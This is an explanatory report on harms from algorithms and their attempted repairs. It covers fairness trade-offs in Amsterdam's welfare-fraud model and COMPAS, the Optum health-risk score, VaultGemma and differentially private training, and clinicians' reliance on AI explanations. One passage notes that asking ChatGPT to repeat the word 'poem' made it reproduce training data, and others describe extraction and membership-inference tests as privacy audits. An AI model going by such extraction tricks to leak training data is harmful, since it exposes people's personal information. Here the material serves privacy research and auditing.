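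Suppose the city had given both groups the same FDR and TPR. The last two factors would be equal, but the first would still be 1.48 for the non-Dutch group and 0.89 for the Dutch group. The model would therefore flag sound non-Dutch applications about two-thirds more often than sound Dutch ones. When the groups' rates of faulty applications differ and the model makes mistakes, the FDR, FPR and TPR cannot all be equal across the groups unless the model never flags a faulty application. A perfect model would equalise all three, but it would flag 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones, which would violate statistical parity.

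The result comes from a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) derived the formula above and showed that both sides could be correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, so a score whose high-risk ratings were equally likely to be right for both groups could not also have equal error rates. Two other research teams reached similar results at about the same time.

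These "true" rates are only recorded rates. If Amsterdam's caseworkers were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, they account for part of the difference between 60% and 47%, and the model's real error rates are unknown.

The theorem rules out equality on every measure at once, but all the measures can still improve together. People often take it to prove more, as Lighthouse Reports does in comparing the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Two hypothetical models with the same *p* of 60% and 47% show how every measure can improve. The first has about the same skill as Smart Check but treats the groups alike, flagging 52% of faulty and 35% of sound applications in each. The second is more accurate, flagging 90% of faulty and 10% of sound applications in each.

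| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Original model | Same skill, equal error rates | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| FDR | 6.3 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| FPR | 18.0 | 0 | 0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |

Without better information about applicants, closing the gap in false positive rates (FPR) doubles the gap in false discovery rates (FDR). Lighthouse saw this pattern in Amsterdam's model, where the correction narrowed the FPR gap and widened the FDR gap. With better information, all four gaps shrink. A city facing this trade-off therefore has a reason to look for better data, as well as a value judgment to make.

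### The correction that worked in testing

Before the pilot, the city ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

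The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers' bias was the opposite of the original model's, as they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Overall, the original model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers it was supposed to replace.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data, which means that some past cases counted for more than others while the model learned. In the standard version of the method, each case gets the weight

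expected share of such cases / actual share of such cases,

where the expected share is what the data would contain if group and label were unrelated. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 past cases involve people with a Western nationality, 280 of them faulty, and 400 involve people with a non-Western nationality, 240 of them faulty. Overall, 52% are faulty. If nationality made no difference, there would be 312 faulty Western cases, so each of the 280 real ones gets a weight of 312 / 280, or 1.11. Each faulty non-Western case gets 208 / 240, or 0.87. Sound Western cases get 0.90 and sound non-Western cases 1.20. In the weighted data both groups are 52% faulty, and the model has less reason to treat signs of a foreign nationality as signs of a faulty application.

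With Amsterdam's weights, the differences in false positive share between Western and non-Western nationalities, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, almost vanished in testing. The model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. In its Algorithm Register entry, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at choosing what to investigate.

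The correction had drawbacks even in testing. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, because the city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents had a higher false positive rate than other applicants before the reweighting, and the gap grew afterwards. The city's own bias analysis could not reveal this because the city had not checked whether applicants had children.

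Reweighting also targets a different measure of fairness from the one the city had chosen. It makes group and label unrelated in the training data, which pushes the model towards statistical parity, so any effect on wrong flags is indirect. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects by simulating two groups with known event rates, running 3,000 simulations for each combination of group size and event rate. The side effects were largest when the group with the higher rate was also a minority. Among its members, the share of real cases that the model missed rose by six percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 people.

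The gap in missed cases between the two groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would not have noticed. In medicine, such a correction leaves sick people untreated. In fraud screening, a missed case mostly benefits the person concerned, at least until the city discovers the error and demands the money back. The simulations assume accurate labels. Ionescu and colleagues note that reweighting may partly correct the error when records undercount one group's cases.

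### Three months of live applications

According to Lighthouse, the pilot ran from June to August 2023, although the register lists April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time its flags had consequences for applicants.

The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. If investigations increase and about the same share of them uncover a problem, more people are investigated needlessly. For applicants as a whole, that probably did more harm than the difference between groups.

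In late November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the city council that the pilot would stop. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. Several members of the team wanted another year of testing. The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had called in March 2022 for the experiment to end. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening every applicant with an algorithm was disproportionate.

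### What could have reversed the bias

The difference may well be due to chance, because the pilot was small. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 8% of all applicants. A 22% difference would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 70 women and 58 men. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's runs from 0.87 to 1.70, so the model could tend to wrongly flag men slightly more often or women far more often. With the same even split, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the model had wrongly flagged at least about a fifth of all applicants. The actual share is not known, so the 22% difference is weak evidence of bias against women.

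The threshold is a good explanation for the extra investigations. In training data where half the cases are faulty, a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that the application is faulty. If only 7% of live applications are faulty and nothing else changes, the same score means a chance of about 9%. To keep the 56% chance, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. Lighthouse also concludes that the threshold was too low and says raising it would have easily solved this part of the problem.

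However, the lower rate of faulty applications cannot be the only thing that changed. Suppose 70 of 1,000 live applicants had faulty applications, and a model flagged half of the faulty applications and a third of the sound ones, roughly as the original did on past cases. It would flag 35 people correctly and 310 wrongly, so about one flag in ten would be right. The pilot's flags were right about as often as the caseworkers', which was probably much more often than one in ten. Ordinary applicants' data must therefore have differed from that of the people caseworkers had singled out in the past, and most ordinary applicants probably got lower scores.

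The lower rate of faulty applications also does not explain why the nationality bias reversed. Suppose the correction equalised the false positive share on data where 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applications were faulty. The FPR would still have been about 31% higher for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of their applications was sound. Nearly all live applicants have sound applications, so their false positive share is almost the same as their FPR. The live results should therefore have shown a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the city found the reverse.

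Overcorrection would be a better explanation. Reweighting lowers the scores of people who resemble past non-Western applicants and raises those of people who resemble Western ones. The city set the size of this adjustment using people who had already attracted suspicion. If the original model was less biased among ordinary applicants, the same adjustment would have been too large for them. But overcorrection cannot explain the reversal between men and women, because the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often than women in testing. That reversal came from something that changed between the test and the pilot, such as the mix of applicants, how staff judged them, or luck.

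The published results suggest that the threshold was a reason for the surplus of investigations, and they show that reweighting alone did not turn the model against women. They cannot be used to distinguish overcorrection from a change in the applicants, or either of them from chance. Scoring the pilot's applications with the original model as well would help, though staff routinely checked only those the live model had flagged. A better design would have added a random sample of unflagged applications and had experts review them on paper, without consequences, as in the earlier test. The city would then have had the rate of faulty applications in each group, which it never had for ordinary applicants.

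It is also unclear whether the model was less fair than the caseworkers during the pilot. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, leaving nothing to compare it with, while Guo and colleagues write that a person reviewed the same applications. Both descriptions may refer to the officers who checked flagged cases. When the project ended, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own analysis. Stopping the pilot probably led to fewer needless investigations, but there is no evidence that it made the remaining ones fairer.

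### A repair that changed the prediction target

Reweighting does not change the labels. Where the label is the problem, developers can train the model to predict something else. This happened with a risk score that UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum sells and American health systems use to select patients for extra care. Here, being flagged benefits the patient, so the harmful error is to pass over someone who is sick.

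Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared Black and White patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker. The model predicted the cost of a patient's future care as a stand-in for need, since sicker people generally cost more. But Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally ill White patients. The model could therefore predict cost accurately for both groups and still underestimate how ill Black patients were. In the terms used for sepsis alerts, cost lacked construct validity as a measure of need, and testing how accurately the model predicted cost would not have exposed the fault.

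Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected for extra help based on the score. To estimate what an unbiased score would have done, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients rose to 46.5% in this simulation, but nobody received extra care as a result.

Optum repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and found that, at the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The researchers then worked unpaid with the company on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. It reduced the bias by 84%, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That would leave about 7,800 of the excess conditions. Optum thanked the researchers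 but called their conclusion "misleading". GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reports that New York's financial regulator told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not biased or stop using it.

Other data support the change of target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a statistic that measures how much two groups' data differ. High-risk Black and White patients differed clearly when they were selected by total cost, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they were selected by number of chronic conditions. Differences remained among lower-risk patients.

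The 84% still measures the score. Obermeyer and colleagues judged the new version by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score, as NIHCM's *Research Insights* explains. They did not follow patients to see whether those who newly qualified got extra care and became healthier. Later accounts do not report this either. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, for example, credits the corrected algorithm only with fairer and more accurate prediction. The repair can improve patients' health only if hospitals adopt the new version and enrol the patients it selects, and if the extra care works.

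## Language models trained with a mathematical privacy guarantee

Privacy researchers have largely settled on one definition of privacy, called differential privacy. It comes with a proof that, if developers follow the training procedure, the finished model can reveal only a limited amount about any one record in its training data. Google used the procedure to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which it released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as the largest open model trained this way from the start.

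Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and repeat them word for word. This can expose personal information, because they learn from huge collections of web pages, some of which contain addresses or medical details. *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (Lausson, 2026) reports that asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" was once enough to make it reproduce data. Deleting names before training offers little protection, because other details can still identify people. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) cites the finding that ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census.

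### What the guarantee promises

Take two sets of training data, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one contains a certain record and the other does not. Training involves chance, so each set could produce many different models. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*] + δ.

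Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely one record can make any result. Delta (δ) is an allowance for results that break that limit. If both were 0, no record could make any difference and the model would learn nothing. Delta should be smaller than one divided by the number of records, because otherwise a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full could satisfy the definition.

Pollsters used the same idea decades before anyone defined it. In a method from 1965, each person flips a coin before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they flip again and say "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. Each answer is true 75% of the time. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. The pollster can still estimate how many people's true answer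 is yes. If 40% say yes, the true share is about 30%.

For a language model, the corresponding secret is whether a particular record was in the training data. If we ignore δ, seeing the model can multiply an observer's odds that the record was included by at most e^ε.

| ε | Odds grow at most by a factor of | A 50% suspicion rises to at most | A 1% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
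| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are upper limits on what any attack can achieve, even one by somebody who already knows all the other records. Real attacks usually achieve less. Cyffers describes a survey that asks people to pick one of 3,790 emoji and randomises the answers. Even at an ε of 9.33, a quarter of the answers would be false. Data can therefore be safe at a large ε, but the guarantee does little to prove it. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, calls the guarantee strong up to an ε of 1, reasonable up to 10 and weak beyond that.

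### How private training works

In ordinary training, the computer calculates how to change every parameter so that the model would better predict a given piece of text. This list of changes is called the text's gradient. The computer averages the gradients over a batch of texts, changes the parameters a little and repeats. An unusual text, such as a page about one patient's illness, can have a very large gradient and leave a recognisable trace in the model.

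Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, adapted this procedure to limit and mask the influence of each example. Their method is called differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each round has six steps:

1. Draw a random batch, with the same small chance of selection for every example.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
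3. Clip the gradients. Any gradient longer than a fixed limit *C* shrinks to length *C*. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise to the total for every parameter. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × *C*, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size and change the parameters accordingly.
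6. Record the privacy loss of this round.

Clipping limits how much one example can contribute, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether the example contributed at all. VaultGemma's training used a σ of about 0.61, an average batch of 517,989 examples and 100,000 rounds. A large batch dilutes the noise because the computer adds it only once per batch. With 1% as many examples, the same noise would be 100 times larger in the average. Google Research's *VaultGemma* lists the drawbacks as less stable training, much larger batches and more computing. To make such large batches practical, Sinha and colleagues shortened the pieces of text the model learns from.

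Every round uses up some privacy, and simply adding the worst cases would give a uselessly high total after thousands of rounds. Abadi and colleagues found a tighter calculation that accounts for how the noise is distributed. For 10,000 rounds that each sample 1% of the data, with σ at 4 and δ at 0.00001, the best earlier method gave an ε of 9.34 and theirs gave 1.26. For someone who starts with a 50% suspicion, that lowers the ceiling on their certainty from 99.99% to 78%. The model is equally private under either calculation, so two values of ε are comparable only if they were calculated in similar ways.

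The guarantee holds however anyone later uses or modifies the finished model, unless they have further access to the training data, whereas the accuracy scores of sepsis alerts changed from hospital to hospital. If the developers implemented the procedure correctly, the second link, from test to real use, is proven for the property that ε measures.

### Protecting a passage or a person

The first problem is that the guarantee covers individual records, and the developer decides what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which is several hundred words long. The guarantee for each sequence has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. If the same sequence occurs twice in the training data, the copies count as two separate records. Sinha and colleagues say their sampling could include a document up to seven times,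 though for most sources the number was fewer than three. A long document also becomes several sequences.

The privacy guarantee weakens when several records concern the same person. For *k* records, ε can rise to *k* times its value for one record, and δ rises too. Someone whose home address is in two of VaultGemma's sequences has a combined ε of up to 4, which allows a 50% suspicion to rise to 98%. With four sequences, the combined ε can reach 8, and the same suspicion can rise to 99.97%. People with many web pages about them have almost no formal protection, although the published ε of 2 is the same for everyone.

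The practical guide's three levels assume that one record contains everything a user contributed, so VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 does not qualify as "reasonable" by that standard. Earlier work on language models that suggest the next word on a phone's keyboard did protect whole users. McMahan and colleagues showed that this was feasible with an acceptable loss of accuracy, according to *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020). They used federated learning, in which each phone trains the model on its owner's typing and sends back only the resulting changes. The developer can then clip a user's whole contribution instead of a single passage. Protecting whole users is much harder with web text, because nobody has a list of which pages concern which person.

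Cyffers warns that ε stops being a good measure once researchers compete to lower it. They can get a low ε by training a model normally on public data and using private training only for a final stage, called fine-tuning, even when the public data overlap with the supposedly private data. Google avoided this by training VaultGemma privately from the start. Choosing a smaller unit of data to protect can also lower ε without giving people more protection.

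### Testing whether the model repeats its training data

Researchers also attack models to see what leaks in practice. There are three common kinds of test.

In a membership inference test, an attacker who has the model tries to tell which records were in its training data. The test measures the attack's true positive rate and false positive rate, and differential privacy limits how high the first can be for a given value of the second. At an ε of 2, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of the records outside the training data can correctly identify at most about 7.4% of the records in it.

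In a second kind of test, auditors plant invented records in the training data and look for traces of them afterwards. Because they know which records they planted, they can check the developer's mathematics and code. If an attack found 40% of the planted records with 1% false alarms, ε would have to be at least 3.7 (the natural logarithm of 40), so a developer who claimed an ε of 2 would have made a mistake.

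Extraction tests measure the harm most directly, because they check whether a model reproduces its training text. Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact copies and no near copies, in which up to 10% of the continuation may differ. Every ordinary model in Gemma, the family of open Google models that includes VaultGemma, had repeated some of its training text.

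Finding no memorised sequences in a million is a good result, but the true rate could still be three in a million, by the rule used earlier for deaths per mile. The training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or almost 13 billion sequences, so about 38,000 sequences could be memorised without such a test finding one. The test also provides little evidence about text that occurs many times, which is the text models are most likely to memorise.

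In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi looked for that kind of text. They gave VaultGemma the first half of each of 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of texts. The model completed 7.6% of the passages exactly, about 1,100, and 9.8% when allowed five attempts at each. One of the completions was the second half of a long code of random-looking characters, which a model could hardly guess.

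This is consistent with the proof, because five copies count as five records with a combined ε of up to 10. But the guarantee is weaker for text that many websites have copied. Private training still seems to help, since Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model trained on the same kind of data, completed 10.9% of the passages and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B completed 10.7%. The gap of about 30% is only a rough estimate of the effect of private training, because Gemma 2 2B is twice VaultGemma's size, larger models memorise more, and Llama learned from different data. The Pile is not Google's training data, so nobody outside the company knows how often VaultGemma saw these passages.

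Much text that is copied many times is harmless, such as software licences. To look for personal details, Diwan and colleagues gave VaultGemma 200 short prompts asking for the phone number, email or address of people with common first names. Two of the answers matched real people. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that these matches do not prove memorisation. A model that has learned how organisations form email addresses could produce a real one by chance.

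Google DeepMind says on its *VaultGemma* product page that it used differential privacy "to prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples". The proof and the test support this claim for a sequence that occurs once, but it is too strong for repeated text. In March 2025, NIST published advice on judging such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues, which gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will ever be able to re-identify a person in a database.

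On 7 December 2026, France's data protection authority and three other public bodies released PANAME, free software that runs several extraction attacks on a model and produces a report. Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* explains that developers in the EU may not assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To stay outside data protection law, they need a documented analysis, which usually includes extraction tests. The French bodies warn that finding no leaks in these tests does not prove that a model has none, and the two different results for VaultGemma illustrate why.

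### What the model lost

VaultGemma's technical report compares the model's scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without a privacy guarantee, and with those of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

| Share of correct answers | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
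| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 probably comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe. A better comparison would use an ordinary model with VaultGemma's size, training data and design.

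The largest relative loss is in general knowledge. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) later examined factual accuracy in more detail by having models write Wikipedia articles from their titles. Software then split each text into single claims and checked them against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was released before these articles were written. Gemma 2 2B, which is larger than VaultGemma but shares its training data, scored 50.3%.

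The privately trained models filled gaps in what they had learned with false statements. Ramesh and colleagues traced this to the models' next-word predictions, which spread probability more thinly over many candidates, including wrong ones. They saw this in GPT-J, an older model that they fine-tuned on new articles with and without privacy. At an ε of 8, 31.6% of its claims about recent AI products were correct, no better than the 32.9% before fine-tuning, compared with 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

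The automatic checker agreed only moderately with human judges, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But students who graded a sample found the same pattern. Among the better articles on AI, they found support in the source text for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's, even with a looser privacy guarantee (ε = 16).

DP-SGD suppresses whatever occurs rarely in the data, whether a patient's diagnosis or an obscure fact about a drug. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 model on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. At an ε of 13 or less, the model failed to learn even facts it was trained on 900 times. That threshold comes from a tiny training set and does not apply to VaultGemma, which did reproduce repeated passages. The experiment still shows why one setting cannot both protect rare secrets and preserve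 rare knowledge.

A clinic that used such a model to answer questions might protect some patients from a data leak but give others wrong information. This is the fourth link, where a new harm can cancel the gain. Ramesh and colleagues measured errors in text, not injuries, so the size of that harm is unknown.

### Larger losses for smaller groups

The loss of accuracy can also be larger for small groups, as Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. One of their models, which classified people's gender from photographs, was less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and private training widened the gap.

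For example, suppose a batch contains 1,000 examples. 990 come from a majority that the model already handles well, and their gradients have length 1. The other ten come from a minority on which the model makes large errors, and their gradients have length 10. In ordinary training, the minority contributes 100 of the 1,090 units of total gradient length, or 9%. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 1 reduces that to 10 of 1,000, or 1%. Noise of ten units is then as large as the minority's entire contribution but only about 1% of the majority's.

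The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) still lists amplifying existing biases as a drawback of DP-SGD, but other work suggests that developers can reduce this effect. Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, found wider gaps between groups with standard private training, but the gaps narrowed when they combined private training with a method that concentrates on the group with the worst results. De Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, found that the gaps mostly shrank or hardly changed when they chose model designs suited to private training.

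Amsterdam's remedy of giving some records more weight is awkward to combine with DP-SGD, because a record with more weight has more influence and needs more noise to mask it. VaultGemma's technical report gives no results for separate groups or dialects, so it is not known whether the model's losses differ between them.

### Leaks that have nothing to do with training

Even perfect protection of the training data would leave other ways for a language model to harm someone's privacy:

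- Companies store conversations with chatbots. A thief or a careless setting can expose them however the developer trained the model.
- Employees paste letters and medical notes into prompts. The model can repeat this text to the wrong person, and the guarantee does not cover it because it was never training data.
- A model can infer facts that a person never shared. If it has learned from thousands of other people that a certain combination of medicines points to HIV, it can draw that conclusion about anyone who mentions the combination. Removing that person's own records from the training data would change almost nothing, so differential privacy does not prevent the inference.
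- A hospital may fine-tune VaultGemma on its patients' records. Those records are protected only if the hospital also trains privately, for which Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* offers tools.

NIST takes a similarly broad view of privacy. On 8 December, NIST (2026) released version 1.1 of its Privacy Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that handle personal data. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* that the new section on AI covers data collected without consent and models that infer sensitive details. In the framework, NIST also stresses that people can be harmed without any breach. For example, smart electricity meters that work as intended can still reveal what people do at home.

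The public draft *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* (Anderson, Gilbert and Grayson, 2025) says that managing privacy risks can make AI systems more trustworthy. It also warns that synthetic data produced with differential privacy may introduce biases into systems trained on them. Its remedies are mostly organisational, such as assigning responsibility and collecting less data. Collecting less data would help against several of the leaks listed above, whereas DP-SGD helps protect only the training data.

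How much harm private training prevents depends on what share of privacy incidents come from memorised training text. Neither Google's technical report nor Diwan and colleagues' test measures that share, since both count passages rather than people who suffered a leak. If memorised text caused 5% of incidents, and private training prevented 30% of those, total privacy incidents would fall by 1.5%. The 5% is invented, and the 30% is the gap that Diwan and colleagues measured on repeated passages, so the result could be far off in either direction. A register that recorded the source of each leak would provide the actual share.

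People also benefit only if a private model replaces an ordinary one. Google trained VaultGemma on the same text as Gemma 2. Gemma 2 has no mathematical privacy guarantee, and anyone can still download it, so people whose details are in that text are as exposed through Gemma 2 as before. VaultGemma's abilities are close to those of a model from 2019, so it is unlikely to replace Gemma 2.

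## Explanations shown to doctors who were given biased advice

An explanation reduces harm only if somebody reads it and decides differently, whereas private training works whatever a model's users do. NIST advises organisations to manage the risk from a lack of explainability by describing how a system functions, in terms suited to the user's role, knowledge and skill. It adds that they can often address risks to interpretability by telling the user why the system made a particular recommendation. NIST bases this on the assumption that people perceive a risk when they cannot make sense of a system's output. But an explanation could make people feel safer without reducing their actual risk.

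The U.S. Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make an AI model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

### Biased advice with and without a heatmap

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians avoid being misled by a faulty AI system. They surveyed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. Each clinician read nine vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients with acute respiratory failure, with their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

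The researchers presented the first two vignettes without AI to measure the clinicians' baseline accuracy. The next six included a model's rating of each diagnosis, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague. *JAMA research* (Miliard) reports that three of the six vignettes with AI used a standard model and three used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

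The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. Each explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas of the X-ray that the model based its prediction on. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and had expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

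Baseline accuracy was 73%. Adding the reported changes to that figure gives the accuracy with each kind of advice:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

The heatmaps recovered 2.2 of the 11.3 percentage points lost to biased advice, or about a fifth, but this difference was not statistically significant. If everyone answered every question, each group made about 2,000 judgements with biased advice, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.8 to 5.2 points. The true interval is wider, because judgements by the same person tend to resemble each other. The heatmaps may therefore have helped modestly, but they are very unlikely to have undone the whole loss.

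Most of that loss came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patient did not have. For a heatmap to help prevent these errors, a clinician has to know that the coloured area influenced the prediction, recognise that the area is irrelevant, conclude that the prediction is unreliable and then make the diagnosis unaided. The accuracy figures do not show which of these steps failed.

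Doctors' accuracy fell by 9.1 points when the biased advice came with heatmaps, but it fell further without them. The study therefore shows that the heatmaps helped little, not that they did harm. Critics of explainability sometimes overstate this result. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), for example, cites the 9.1-point fall while arguing that transparency can be counterproductive.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

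Researchers define appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Average accuracy cannot distinguish these two errors. Suppose three groups of doctors each disagree with an AI system about 200 patients. The AI is right about 150 of them and the doctors about the other 50. For each patient, the doctors then either keep their answer or switch to the AI's.

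| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that always switches | 150 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 150 of 200 |
| Group that switches sometimes | 120 of 150 | 30 of 50 | 150 of 200 |
| Group that is hard to persuade | 100 of 150 | 50 of 50 | 150 of 200 |

All three groups are right 75% of the time. The first group never catches an error, while the third rejects one in three pieces of correct advice. If the AI were right about only 50 of the 200 patients, the first group's accuracy would drop to 25%. The third group's would rise to about 92% if it kept accepting two-thirds of the correct advice and rejecting all of the wrong advice.

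Jabbour's figures show how this could happen in a hospital. Without heatmaps, the gain of 2.9 points and the loss of 11.3 points cancel out if one prediction in five is biased. The clinicians' average accuracy would still be 73%, and anyone who checked only the average would miss that some patients were getting worse diagnoses.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited and could revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

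They also judged whether the cited sources supported the model's answer, and that judgement went with large differences in reliance:

| Physician's view of the sources | Right advice accepted by physicians who were wrong at first | Wrong advice rejected by physicians who were right at first |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

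Trusting the sources was reasonable, because the model was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found support and on 66% of the others. That trust was a problem when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. However, the numbers are small, and the sources were not randomly assigned. Physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

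### Explanations from language models

Doctors today often see explanations as paragraphs of text instead of heatmaps. The best evidence for text explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI, with GPT-4's answer alone, with a list of five possible diagnoses and short justifications, or with a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the answer (0.3 to 14.2).

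Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice do not support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the answer alone. Only the list of five did worse, at 80.0%. Compared with the answer alone, step-by-step reasoning mainly made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

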